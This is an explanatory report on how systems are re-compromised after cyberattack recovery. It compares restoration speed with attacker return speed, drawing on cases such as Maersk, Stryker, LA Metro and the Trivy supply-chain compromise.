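# Re-infection after recovery: restoration speed against attacker speed

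## Restoring a system and keeping it clean

Recovery from a cyberattack means returning computers to service after an intruder has damaged them, locked them or taken control of them. Re-infection is any renewed compromise of a restored system, meaning that an attacker can again read, change or control it without permission. It can happen through malware, a stolen password or the flaw that let the intruder in the first time. Recovery achieves little if an attacker can return sooner than defenders can rebuild a system. A firm that spends ten days rebuilding its systems and loses them again on the eleventh gains only one day of work. How often that happens depends on how quickly defenders rebuild, how quickly attackers return, and whether the first recovery fully removed the attacker's access.

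### How an intrusion and a response unfold

An intrusion starts when an attacker gets onto one machine, usually through a software flaw or by tricking an employee. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025 began with an exploited flaw and 11% with a deceptive phone call. The first machine is seldom the attacker's goal, so they collect passwords on it and use them to log in to others. Along the way they set up footholds, which are anything an attacker leaves behind or keeps that gives continued access, such as a hidden program, a new administrator account or a copied key. Damage usually comes last. In a ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts the victim's files and demands money for the decryption key, often after copying the data out.

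Sophos's *Lockbit, Hive, and BlackCat attack automotive supplier in triple ransomware attack* describes three attacks on one company in the spring of 2022. A firewall rule had exposed one of the supplier's management servers to the internet through Remote Desktop, the Windows tool for controlling a machine remotely. In mid-April an attacker from the Lockbit ransomware group entered through that server and moved on to a domain controller, which holds a copy of the company's login directory and answers login requests. The attacker extracted passwords, copied data and encrypted files on nineteen machines on 1 May. Two hours later, while Lockbit's encryption was still running, a second attacker entered through the same server and encrypted sixteen machines with the Hive ransomware. The supplier's IT staff then restored most of the infected systems to their state on 30 April. A day after that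 restoration, a third attacker, using BlackCat, connected from the same management server to domain controllers and file servers, installed a legitimate remote-access tool to keep access, spent a week copying data and encrypted six machines on 15 May.

Responding to an intrusion also happens in stages. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. In practice, that means cutting machines off the network and blocking the attacker's connections. The next stage, eradication, means deleting malware, disabling the accounts the attacker took over and fixing every flaw they exploited. Restoration then returns a system to working order, either from a backup or by rebuilding it from trusted software.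 The supplier skipped straight to restoration. Its staff brought the machines back while the firewall rule still let anyone on the internet try to get in, and in doing so they destroyed some of the evidence that Sophos later needed.

Defenders restore systems before they have finished removing the attacker mostly because every day of downtime costs money and removal has no obvious end. In *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, an earlier NIST publication, Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2016) want investigators to have high confidence that they know how the attacker keeps access before recovery starts in earnest. They note that most targeted attacks in large campaigns involve several well-hidden footholds, and that a premature recovery can alert the attacker, who then changes tactics. They accept that ransomware may impose a deadline and force defenders to work from incomplete information.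 The law firm A&O Shearman is more open to early restoration in *Who Decides Which Systems Come Back First After An Attack?* (2026). Its lawyers have supported a phased return in many recoveries while the forensic investigation was still open, and they argue that waiting for certainty can do more harm than taking a well-judged risk.

The two positions are closer than they seem. A&O Shearman's main example of a system to restore early is a phone or video service that an outside provider runs in the cloud, apart from the victim's own network. The attacker is unlikely to get in through such a service. A domain controller is riskier, and the law firm's argument does not support switching one back on while the attacker's accounts are still in it.

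### Running, restored and clean

A *running* system does its job for its users. A system is *restored* once somebody has returned it to working order after an attack. It is *clean* if it contains no code, account, key or setting that gives the attacker access. People who report on a recovery tend to use these three words interchangeably.

Before an attack is discovered, the victim's systems are normally running with the intruder already on them. They can also remain compromised after they are restored, usually because of the age of the backup. A&O Shearman's lawyers point out that a copy made after the attacker's entry may contain the malicious software, or the weakness that let it in, while restoring an older copy may lose the firm weeks or months of data. The supplier chose a backup from 30 April, the day before the encryption. But the Lockbit attacker had been on the network since mid-April,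 and Sophos found signs of an unauthorised Remote Desktop session on the domain controller as far back as December 2021. The 30 April backup would have brought back whatever intruders had installed by then.

The first two conditions are easy to check, because staff can see that a server answers and they know whether they restored it. They can only infer that it is clean from having searched and found nothing, and attackers work to hide what they leave behind. Nelson and colleagues list these checks separately in their guidance, asking defenders to verify the integrity of restored assets, restore the systems and services, and confirm normal operation. They also put the search for traces of compromise before a system's return to production use. In *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist for victims, the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly warns that if staff have set up a separate network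 for rebuilt machines during recovery, they should let only clean ones onto it.

Few organisations have all their systems in the same condition. Bartock and colleagues describe recovery as a gradient, with some systems further along than others. A company that announces it has "recovered" may mean that its main services are running, that most machines have been restored from backup or, more rarely, that investigators have found and closed every foothold.

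A rebuilt server that still has the old software flaw is clean but not safe, because an attacker can exploit the flaw.

### Who comes back

When a restored system falls again, one of three things has happened.

An intruder may still have access after a system is restored. Bartock and colleagues give the example of a firm that recovers its directory while the adversary still has an account that can manage it, so the adversary carries on despite the rebuilding. Sometimes the foothold is on equipment that nobody thought to rebuild. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that espionage groups install in the memory of network appliances, which often cannot run ordinary security software. Reinstalling Windows on every computer a firm owns would not remove it, and it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. Intruders using it have gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

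An intruder can also return after defenders have removed them, using a route left open, such as a stolen password that still works or a flaw that nobody fixed. Bartock and colleagues warn that if recovery staff overlook such a weakness, adversaries may be able to exploit it again immediately. Returning this way takes the attacker some effort, but not much, because they already know the network.

The last possibility is that a new attacker uses the same flaw, as the BlackCat attacker did at the supplier. Such an attacker only has to find the exposed server with a scan, and needs no existing foothold or grudge.

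The two events need different remedies. Correcting a firewall rule that lets strangers reach a vulnerable server doesn't remove an intruder who already has an administrator account, and replacing every password leaves the faulty rule in place. It can be hard to tell which event has occurred. Sophos thought the December 2021 session might have been an early scouting visit by one of the three groups, or the work of an access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the way in. If a broker sold the same access three times, the supplier's apparently new attackers were customers of someone who had known the network for months. Such sales are common. Kutscher reports that an earlier compromise was the way in for 30% of the ransomware operations that Mandiant investigated in 2025, twice the previous year's share. CISA tells victims to treat ransomware as possible evidence of an older,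 unresolved intrusion, and to look for that intrusion before they rebuild from backups.

Counts of repeat victims are a poor guide to re-infection. ITPro's *Nearly one-third of ransomware victims are hit multiple times* reports a survey by Barracuda, a company that sells security products, which found that 57% of organisations had suffered a successful ransomware attack within twelve months, and that 31% of those victims had suffered more than one. A second attack may come from the same intruder or a different one, and may hit a different part of the company. The 31% figure makes it plausible that re-infection is common, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

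### Time to restore and time to re-compromise

Two measurements describe the contest between defender and attacker. The time to restore, R, runs from a compromise until the system is back in service. The time to re-compromise, C, runs from restoration until the next compromise of the same system.

R starts with the compromise, so it is longer than the figure most firms have in mind. An organisation's recovery-time objective, its target for how long a service may be down, leaves out the days an intruder spends inside before anything breaks. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intruder had been in the network for 14 days before anyone noticed. Even prompt discovery may not shorten R much. In September 2026 attackers broke into DIVD, a Dutch vulnerability-disclosure institute, and left the work after entry to AI agents. According to Symantec's analysis, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security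 Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026), detection took 19 minutes, but the response began only after 19 hours and containment took nine more, so R had already passed a day before anyone could safely have restored a machine.

C is zero if the intruder never left, because the system is already compromised when it comes back, however fast it was rebuilt. In the other two events C is positive, and defenders can lengthen it by closing routes and fixing flaws. At the supplier, C was about a day.

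If a system is repeatedly compromised and restored, it alternates between a period R, in the attacker's hands or under repair, and a period C of clean service. The share of time it spends in clean service depends on R divided by C, so neither number means much alone. That share is half whether both periods last ten days or both last one hour. A firm that restores in one day but loses the system again two hours later has clean service for about 8% of the time, while a firm that takes ten days and then keeps the system clean for a year has it for 97%. The ratio doesn't capture all the harm. Restoring a system does not recover data that an attacker has copied, and a hospital may be unable to bear ten days of outage however good the following year is. R and C are also not independent, because the quickest way to shorten R is to skip the search for footholds, which can reduce C to zero.

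A hypothetical firm has 1,000 Windows machines, all under one Active Directory, the Microsoft directory service that controls who can log in to what on most corporate Windows networks. Its staff need eight hours to rebuild one machine and ten days to restore the whole firm, so they finish 100 machines a day and, working around the clock, have about 33 in progress at any time. If they discover an attack at once, R is eight hours for a machine they start on immediately and ten days for the last one.

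If an attacker could retake any machine two days after its restoration, a single machine, rebuilt on its own each time, would be clean and in service for 48 of every 56 hours, which is tolerable. The firm as a whole would be much worse off, because the first machines restored would be retaken during the third day, while at least 700 others were still waiting for their first rebuild.

AI may shorten C, R or both. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's threat analysts found a server on which an attacker's AI agents compared web applications before and after a patch, worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it with no human involved. Defenders could use similar agents to find footholds and rebuild machines. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches, and people disagree about whether attackers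 or defenders will gain more from it in future.

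## Recovery-time objectives and how long restorations take

Most organisations set a target for how quickly they will restore a system, but few meet it after an attack. Fenix24, which rebuilds networks after ransomware attacks, compared the results of more than 800 clients with stated targets of 24 to 48 hours, and only four came close (Mascellino, 2026, *Most Firms Unable to Recover Quickly from Ransomware*). Firms that hire a specialist to rebuild their network have usually suffered badly, so the figure is probably too pessimistic for victims in general. Part of the gap also exists because planners developed these targets with accidents in mind.

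### Targets written for accidents

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), written for US government agencies, defines the maximum tolerable downtime as the longest outage of a business process, such as invoicing, that its owner will accept. The recovery-time objective (RTO) is the longest that a system the process depends on can be unavailable before the harm to the process and to other systems becomes unacceptable. The RTO normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff need time to work through the backlog once the system is back.

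The recovery-point objective is the point in time before an outage to which an organisation can recover its data, given its most recent backup. If a firm copies its database every midnight and the disk fails at noon, it loses twelve hours of work.

In the example in NIST's guide, an agency can go 72 hours without invoicing but only 30 without preparing reports, and the underlying systems have recovery-time objectives (RTOs) of 12 to 36 hours. Planners then weigh the cost of downtime against the cost of faster recovery. Tape backups are cheap but slow, while a mirrored system, a second copy that runs in parallel, is expensive but can take over almost at once. Systems that support an agency's essential functions have the strictest limit, at no more than 12 hours of downtime.

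Swanson and colleagues consider disruptions ranging from a short power cut or a failed disk to a fire. Their preventive measures include generators, smoke detectors and water sensors, and they advise storing backups far enough away that one disaster cannot reach both sites. They mention attacks but assign them to a separate response plan, which an organisation may attach as an appendix.

After an attack, unlike after a fire, an organisation may not know what happened, its latest backup may be compromised, and restoring its systems may let the attacker back in. Even the most expensive option in the guide offers little protection, because a mirrored system copies an attacker's encryption or new administrator account just as it copies genuine data. NIST's newer guidance on incidents, by Nelson and colleagues and by Bartock and colleagues, adds searching for footholds and checking restored systems.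 An organisation that took its RTO from the older kind of planning exercise has allowed no time for either.

### What an attack adds to the clock

Defenders need a backup from before the attacker got in, so they first have to establish when that happened. Restoring from that far back can mean missing the recovery-point objective. If an intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases, a firm with a one-day objective would lose two weeks of data despite backing up every night.

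The next job is to check the copy, partly because the entry date may be wrong and partly because attackers go after backups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Recovery Takes 20 Days for the Typical Victim, Report Finds* (2026) reports that attackers had tried to log in to the victim's backup console in at least 7% of the recovery cases studied by Rubrik, which sells backup software. A&O Shearman's lawyers often find that backups depend in some way on the system that controls who can log in to what, which some firms discover only when they need the copies. An attacker who controls that system has a route to the backups too.

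Defenders must also replace passwords, keys and tokens, which on a Windows network means repairing Active Directory, a job with its own difficulties.

A firm might have an RTO of eight hours for its order system and staff who can rebuild it in that time. But if they first need two days to establish when the attacker got in, half a day to find and fetch an older backup, a day to check it and another day to replace credentials, the rebuild starts after four and a half days. These durations are invented, and a well-drilled team could do some of the work in parallel. However, the team can't choose a backup until it knows when the attacker got in, and practising the rebuild doesn't help it find that date sooner.

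Conflict between recovery specialists and in-house IT staff also delays restoration. The specialists usually block connections between systems to keep the attacker out. A&O Shearman's lawyers describe IT staff who question or bypass these blocks to keep the business running, and each time the specialists have to resolve the problem before restoration can continue.

### Five restorations

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost its network on 27 June 2017 to NotPetya, malware that spread by itself and destroyed data on the machines it reached. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He thought the job would normally take at least six months, as Supply Chain Dive reports, and said volume fell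 20% while staff worked essentially without IT.

Deloitte, which sent more than 130 people to help, gives different figures. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, its paper, puts the rebuild of all Maersk's technology at five weeks and the number of infected PCs at over 60,000. The ten-day figure may cover only the machines Maersk needed in order to trade, while the five-week figure covers everything. Neither account is independent. Five weeks is the safer figure for the time to restore (R) of the last machines, and it still implies restoring about 1,700 PCs a day, a pace few firms could find the people to match.

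On 11 March 2026, attackers used Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing devices remotely, to wipe thousands of machines at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Handala, the Iran-linked group that took responsibility, claimed to have wiped 200,000.

Stryker prioritized the systems that customers, ordering and shipping depended on, and brought back its critical production lines based on patients' needs (*Customer Updates*, 2026). MassDevice (2026) reports that ordering and most manufacturing had returned by late March. Stryker's chief executive later told investors that the factories were fully operational as of the week of 1 April, according to MarketBeat. In a 9 April filing covered by MedTech Dive (2026), the company said that ordering and distribution were also fully restored. The factories therefore took about three weeks to restore, and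 the commercial systems took no more than 29 days.

Stryker began restoring before it fully understood the intrusion. On 15 March, with restoration under way, it told customers there was no evidence of malware. By 23 March it had announced that investigators had found a malicious file, which the intruder had used to run commands and hide their activity. Stryker said that the file could not spread and that the company had removed the intruder. Another victim might find in the second week that the malware can spread or that the intruder still has access.

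LA Metro, the Los Angeles transit agency, detected an intruder on 16 March 2026 and cut off employees' access to many administrative systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Metro confirms it was hacked* (2026), staff then began checking that each of about 1,400 servers was clean before reconnecting it. They had not finished by 2 April, so they had averaged fewer than about 82 servers a day since the intruder was detected.

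Staff had to check 1,400 servers, but nobody has shown that all of them were infected. Most were probably virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. Dataminr (2026), a threat-tracking company, reports the attackers' unverified claim to have controlled about 1,421 virtual machines on 28 physical hosts. If the claim is true, staff could inspect nearly all of the servers remotely, and the long delay came from checking them rather than from moving or replacing equipment.

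Two more cases from 2026 show that an organisation's size is a poor predictor of its recovery time. Jones (2026) reports in *Suisun City returns to regular operations weeks after disruptive malware attack* that Suisun City, a small Californian municipality, took more than a month to return to regular operations after malware forced it to declare a state of emergency. Greig (2026) reports in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* that the university's hospitals and medical school took about two days. They were diverting ambulances on a Monday in October and announced on the Wednesday that every facility was fully functional. The gang that apparently carried out the attack apologised for it, so the case may not be typical. Two days is also a short time to search a hospital network for footholds, and the announcement does not establish whether the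 systems were clean.

### An outage without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes happened because a configuration file supplied 21 input fields to a program that expected 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), engineers found the fault and withdrew the file within 78 minutes.

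Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. Somebody had to restart each one in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file by hand, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT* describes. Some customers had systems back within hours. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the programs it installs on customers' machines, were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update. The remaining 1% is within normal week-to-week variation.

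These percentages overstate the recovery, because they count all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. If a fifth of the sensors had gone down, for example, 97% online would mean that only 85% of the crashed machines were working again.

The repairs were otherwise fairly straightforward. The people doing them knew the cause within hours and had a remedy that worked. They didn't have to work out when an attacker had got in or replace any passwords, and the data on the machines was intact. Recovery still took from hours to more than a week, which suggests that a plan to restore a large number of computers in a day is optimistic even when nobody is attacking them.

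Recovery took ten days for CrowdStrike's customers and three or four weeks for Stryker, but the difference can't all be attributed to Stryker having an attacker. Stryker's attackers wiped machines, and reinstalling a wiped computer takes longer than deleting one file, as CrowdStrike's customers had to do. Those customers were also thousands of separate organisations working at the same time, each with its own staff. LA Metro is better evidence of how much an attacker delays recovery, since its staff spent more than two weeks making sure that servers were safe to reconnect.

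### What surveys measure

Security vendors produce most of the figures on recovery times. In the largest recent survey, Sophos (2026) questioned 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries between January and March, all from organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. More than half of the organisations were running again within a week, and the average recovery took roughly three weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Ransom demands are down, email is the top way attackers get in* (2026). Everywan, a vendor that republished the results, puts the share running again within a week at 55%, with 16% back in under a day.

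Recovery takes three weeks on average, although most victims need less than one, because a minority take much longer. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026) calls the American pattern bimodal, with 53% of victims recovering within a week and a second group taking far longer. In Britain, 55% recovered within a week, but 16% needed between one and six months, according to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026). Recovery time varied somewhat with size within the survey, and the largest organisations took the longest, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026).

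The share of ransomware victims that recovered within a week rose from 35% in the 2024 edition of Sophos's report to 53% in the 2025 edition, according to SC Media's *Ransomware report*, but it rose by only about two points in 2026.

Rubrik found much slower recoveries, with a median of 20 days. Only 32% of victims had finished within two weeks, and 28% took more than six weeks. The two companies measure different things. Sophos includes attacks that defenders stopped early, and attackers encrypted data in only 56% of its cases. It also relies on respondents' memories and their own definitions of recovery. Rubrik counts from the start of recovery until full restoration and case closure, and its sample includes victims whose damage was serious enough to need a recovery case. Sophos's figures are therefore the better guide to how likely a victim is to recover quickly, while Rubrik's better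 indicate how long it takes to restore a badly damaged network.

Neither company measures R, which starts with the compromise. Adding Mandiant's median of 14 undetected days to Rubrik's 20 days gives about five weeks. This is only a rough estimate, because medians cannot strictly be added and the two sets of victims differ, but it is far longer than a target of 24 to 48 hours.

Recovery can also be incomplete. *Organisations delusional about ransomware recovery capability* (Tredger, 2026) covers a report by Veeam, another seller of backup software, which surveyed more than 900 senior IT, security and risk leaders. Although 90% of the organisations were confident that they could recover from a cyber incident, fewer than a third of ransomware victims got all their data back, and the average recovered was 72% of the affected data. Veeam attributes some of the confidence to experience with smaller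 incidents, and some to RTOs that nobody has tested from end to end. Veeam has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells recovery products, though Fenix24's figure of four clients out of 800 is consistent with it.

### The cost of waiting for certainty

Defenders who delay restoring a network reduce the risk of losing it again, but they are certain to lose more working days. If searching for *w* extra days before restoring lowers the chance of re-infection by *p*, and a second outage would last *L* days, the search is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *w*.

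A firm that needs ten days to rebuild its network might consider searching for two more days. If the extra search cuts the chance of re-infection from 30% to 5%, it saves 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 days of expected outage, and the firm should wait. If it cuts the chance only from 15% to 5%, it saves one day of expected outage but adds two days of delay. This calculation leaves out whatever an attacker steals on the second visit, which is a reason to lean towards waiting. It also assumes that every lost day is equally harmful. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities during an incident.

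The harm done by a lost day varies greatly between victims. LA Metro's trains and buses ran throughout. The Straits Times' *Iranian hackers responsible for Los Angeles transit system breach, Israeli researchers say* cites local media reports that some arrival screens failed and passengers could not add money to their cards, but the agency still had time to inspect 1,400 servers. Stryker's factories and orders were at a standstill, and late deliveries of personalised implants delayed some patients' operations. A hospital that is diverting ambulances has an even stronger reason to restore early.

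A&O Shearman's lawyers propose reducing the dilemma by restoring fewer systems at first. They estimate that an organisation may need only 20% to 30% of its systems for a minimum level of operations. Staff could then check those systems thoroughly and leave the rest switched off while the investigation continues. Working out which systems to restore is hard because an ordering system, for example, may depend on several others that few people in the business have heard of. Firms often protect those supporting systems less well.

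The lawyers also advise restoring existing systems rather than building new ones. Some victims want to start again with new equipment because they fear the old machines are still infected. But older applications often fail on new core systems, and reversing the change can delay restoration by weeks. The lawyers argue that restoring is quicker, provided staff fix the specific weaknesses the attacker used. Staff can do this only if investigators have found all of those weaknesses, and a firm that restores early does so before they have finished looking.

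In TechRadar's *AI is breaking the prevention first mindset*, an executive at Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, says he thinks teams are right to pause before restoring systems, because returning them too quickly can trigger re-infection. He objects to the committees and approvals that slow decisions down. He recommends that organisations rehearse their recoveries and agree beforehand who may decide what, which would save time without making the checks less thorough.

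### What automation can shorten

Automation helps most when every machine needs the same repair. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July 2024, three days into the outage, and two days later reported that more than 97% of its sensors were online. It did not publish how much of that progress came from automation, and customers had been repairing machines by hand since the first morning. Repairing a wiped or encrypted network is less uniform, because staff have to restore many different applications in order of their dependencies.

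There is much less measured evidence that AI shortens recovery. The Halcyon executive says attackers operate continuously while defenders must wait for approval, but he gives no figures. Defenders can also rehearse and agree on decisions without AI.

Rubrik's data suggest a limit to how much faster investigation could shorten recovery. In its cases, 68% of forensic findings arrived within two days of detection, while the median recovery took 20 days. If investigation occupied the first two of those days and AI made it instantaneous, recovery would still take 18 days. The time saved could be larger, since the remaining third of the findings may include one that delays the whole recovery, such as the date the attacker got in. AI might also help with the later stages, by checking servers or working out which applications depend on which. A large time saving seems plausible for work like LA Metro's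 server-by-server review.

Other parts of a recovery depend on people and equipment. Managers have to accept the risk of switching a system back on, and somebody must verify the identity of each employee who asks for a new password. Maersk had to install tens of thousands of PCs. Off-site backups may have to be transported, and Swanson and colleagues advise planners to find out the storage company's opening hours.

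Data also takes time to copy. LA Metro's attackers claimed to have wiped 500 terabytes. Copying that much back at a constant ten gigabits per second would take about four and a half days.

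## How a restored system is compromised again

An attacker can get back into a restored system by five routes, and real cases often involve more than one. A full rebuild, the most thorough way to restore a machine, reliably closes only two of the five. In a full rebuild, staff erase the machine, reinstall everything from trusted software and copy the data back.

| Route | How the attacker gets back in | Does a full rebuild close it? |
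|---|---|---|
| Surviving foothold | The clean-up misses a hidden program, account or setting | Yes, on the machine that staff rebuild |
| Contaminated backup | The copy dates from after the intruder's arrival | Yes, if staff copy back only data, and check it |
| Uncancelled credential | A stolen password, key or token still works | No |
| Open entry flaw | The original weakness is still there | Only if the new installation happens to fix it |
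| Compromised neighbour | The attacker connects from another machine | No |

### A credential that still works

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known security flaws. Many developers run it automatically each time they build their software. The company Aqua Security maintains it on GitHub, a site where developers store and build code. In late February 2026 attackers broke into the project there, and they used their access to spread malware on 19 March and again on 22 March.

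According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated build system and extracted a privileged access token, which works as a password for programs. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), an outside analysis from Boost Security, dates the theft to 27 February. The attacker submitted a code change that let them copy the build system's secrets from the build machine's memory. One of these secrets was the token for aqua-bot, an account that Aqua's automation used in at least 33 workflows. Boost Security's scanner had identified the weak workflow the previous November.

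The next day, a campaign called hackerbot-claw tested the stolen token by making aqua-bot create new branches of the Trivy code, named with the same robot and lobster emoji as hackerbot-claw's own submissions. The name suggests an automated bot, perhaps an AI agent, but neither Aqua nor Proulx establishes how much the software did without human direction. Aqua says only that attackers stole the token. The incident is therefore poor evidence about the speed of AI, though it is good evidence about credentials.

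Aqua disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials. It later found that this rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker had kept access through credentials that still worked. The rotation also appears to have been gradual. Proulx at first reported that nobody had replaced aqua-bot's token, then published a correction after another researcher, Adnan Khan, noticed that a scheduled job that used the token had failed six times in a row. The failures began early on 28 February and ended on the evening of 1 March. Somebody probably cancelled the old token about 36 hours before the job received a working replacement.

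Neither account identifies the credential that let the attacker back in. Aqua may have missed one. Or one stolen credential may still have worked while staff were installing replacements for others, letting the attacker copy the new ones as they arrived. According to Proulx, as of 20 March Aqua had not replaced the key it had used since 2019 to sign some of its software packages. Somebody with that key could pass off a forged package as Aqua's, but could not log in to GitHub with it.

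For the next eighteen days Trivy seemed back to normal, and a new version came out on 3 March. Meanwhile the attacker set up a web address that differed from Aqua's by two swapped letters, and prepared code changes under the names of real developers.

At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected nearly all the version labels of trivy-action, a packaged step that lets developers add Trivy to their builds. More than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to trivy-action. Developers who had specified an old version by its label now got malware. It copied passwords and keys from the build, then ran the genuine scan so that nothing looked wrong.

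Aqua Security says it contained the attack at about 20:38, just under three hours after it began. That is too early, because Aqua's list of affected components shows that trivy-action remained dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, twelve hours after the attack began. Proulx also reports that aqua-bot published altered releases of a related tool after 22:00, although Aqua considers that tool safe from 21:44. Proulx's time is less certain than Aqua's list, because Proulx published within a day of the attack and has since corrected two claims.

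Aqua released safe versions and guidance on 20 March. At about 16:00 UTC on 22 March, less than three days after containment, the attacker published two more malicious copies of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. That evening, internal Aqua code appeared publicly on GitHub. Aqua discovered the new activity while it was bringing in Sygnia, an incident-response company, to help with the first attack.

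The attack on 19 March may have given the attacker the access needed for the one on 22 March. According to Proulx, the build that produced the malicious version had access to Aqua's login for Docker Hub, where the next malicious copies appeared. Aqua has not confirmed the connection. If the connection is real, the list of credentials that needed replacing had grown since 1 March, and a team that replaced everything on the original list would still have left the attacker a way in.

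The attacker held a working credential throughout the eighteen quiet days, so the time to re-compromise (C) was zero. The delay reflects only when the attacker chose to act. In any case where outsiders can see the damage but not the access that preceded it, the quiet period may likewise be longer than C.

### Why credentials have to go together

Suppose an attacker has stolen two tokens, A and B, from an organisation. Token B gives read access to the store where the organisation keeps its secrets. On Monday staff cancel A and put its replacement in the store, and the attacker uses B to copy it. On Tuesday they cancel B. Both stolen tokens are now useless and staff have completed every item on their checklist, but the attacker has a working copy of the new A.

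Staff can avoid this by cancelling A and B together, and creating replacements only after both have stopped working. If they create the new tokens first, to keep the business running, an attacker who can still read the store can take them. On many services, the old token also keeps working after a replacement is created, until somebody cancels it.

Cancelling every token at once disrupts work, because each program that relies on a token stops until it receives a new one, as Aqua's scheduled job did. A large company may have thousands of such programs and no complete record of which token each one uses, so its staff have good reason to replace the tokens gradually. Monday's replacements in the example above removed none of the risk, though staff working this way may believe that each replacement removes part of it.

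A list of stolen credentials can also be incomplete from the start, because an intruder with enough rights can create new accounts or tokens that will not appear on any of the organisation's lists. On a Windows network, some of these can be in Active Directory.

Rebuilding machines does not stop an attacker who holds a valid token. GitHub creates a new standard build machine for each job, so a project that uses these machines rebuilds them many times a day, but anyone with a valid token can start another job. After the March attacks, Aqua locked down every automated action, service account and token across its open-source projects and began to move away from long-lived tokens. By 1 April it was finishing its investigation and had reported no further return by the attackers.

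### A foothold that outlives the clean-up

When the malicious version of Trivy ran on a developer's own computer, it wrote a second program into the user's settings folder and set it to keep running. That program waited five minutes and then checked an internet address for something to download. Aqua Security reports that on 20 March the address led only to a joke video. By 22 March it was supplying a working payload, and it went offline that evening.

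If a developer read the warning on 20 March, deleted the bad version of Trivy and installed a safe one, the attacker's other program would still have been running two days later, because replacing Trivy removes only Trivy's files. Aqua therefore tells users to look for the extra file by name. Aqua can name the file because researchers had analysed the malware, which put the same file in the same place on every infected computer. An intruder who works by hand, however, can leave something different on each machine.

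A full rebuild would have wiped the disk, including this foothold. Attackers can still return after a rebuild if their foothold is on equipment that nobody rebuilds, as with the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network appliances.

A rebuild can also reinfect a system if the official source of its software has been compromised. Anybody who rebuilt a server on the evening of 19 March and installed the newest Trivy from its official source would have put the malware on a clean machine. The altered releases of trivy-action looked authentic because GitHub displayed "Immutable" badges beside them and the attacker had copied the author names, dates and messages of the original code changes. A careful check would have shown that the forgeries lacked the originals' digital signatures.

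### Backups that contain the intruder

A backup can bring an intruder back, depending on when it was made and what it copies. An image of a whole machine includes its programs, scheduled tasks, local accounts and settings, so restoring it also restores any foothold the attacker had in them. A backup of data alone restores much less, but it can still be unsafe, because a folder of documents can include scripts and a database often has its own user accounts, one of which may be the attacker's.

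A firm may not have a backup from before the break-in. Half of the intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases had been in the network for 14 days or more before anyone noticed them. A firm that keeps daily backups for only two weeks would have no such backup in about half of these cases.

Individual machines can usually be restored from more recent clean copies, because an intruder reaches them at different times. If an attacker enters through a web server on the 1st of the month and reaches the payroll server on the 12th, a copy of the payroll server from the 11th is free of that attacker's footholds. Using it keeps eleven more days of data than restoring everything to the last day of the previous month. But staff must know when the attacker reached each machine, which takes more investigation than finding a single date of entry, and a mistake about one server can let the intruder back into all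 of them.

Restoring from an old backup, even a clean one, also undoes repairs. If staff reset the passwords on a server and then restore it from a copy made ten days earlier, any accounts stored on that server will accept the stolen passwords again. Software updates and corrected settings are lost too. Staff therefore need to repeat these repairs after the restoration, before the machine reconnects to anything.

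In a documented case, an automotive supplier that suffered three ransomware attacks in 2022 had a contaminated backup, because the Lockbit attacker was already inside its network when the company made it. The backup probably didn't cause the third attack, because the BlackCat attacker came in through the same exposed server as the others and didn't need anything Lockbit had left behind. It can be hard to prove that a contaminated backup caused a re-infection, because a victim who restored in a hurry has usually left other ways in.

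### A neighbour that is still compromised

A restored machine has to reconnect to other machines to be useful, and the attacker may still control any of them. At the automotive supplier, the BlackCat attacker reached the restored machines through the management server. These connections can look ordinary because administrators use management servers to connect to other machines. Malware that spreads by itself, like NotPetya at Maersk, doesn't need a person to make the connection.

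Reinfection from other machines on the network is most dangerous early in a recovery, when staff reconnect the first restored machines while most of the others may still be compromised. Rebuilding the restored machines more thoroughly does not remove the compromise from the others.

The neighbours that re-infect a restored system may be projects or companies instead of machines. According to Aqua Security, the attacker also tried to use aqua-bot to plant credential-stealing code in tfsec and traceeshark, two of Aqua's other open-source projects. Aqua had not confirmed that the code stole anything. If it had worked and Aqua had cleaned only Trivy, the attacker would have kept collecting new credentials through the other two projects.

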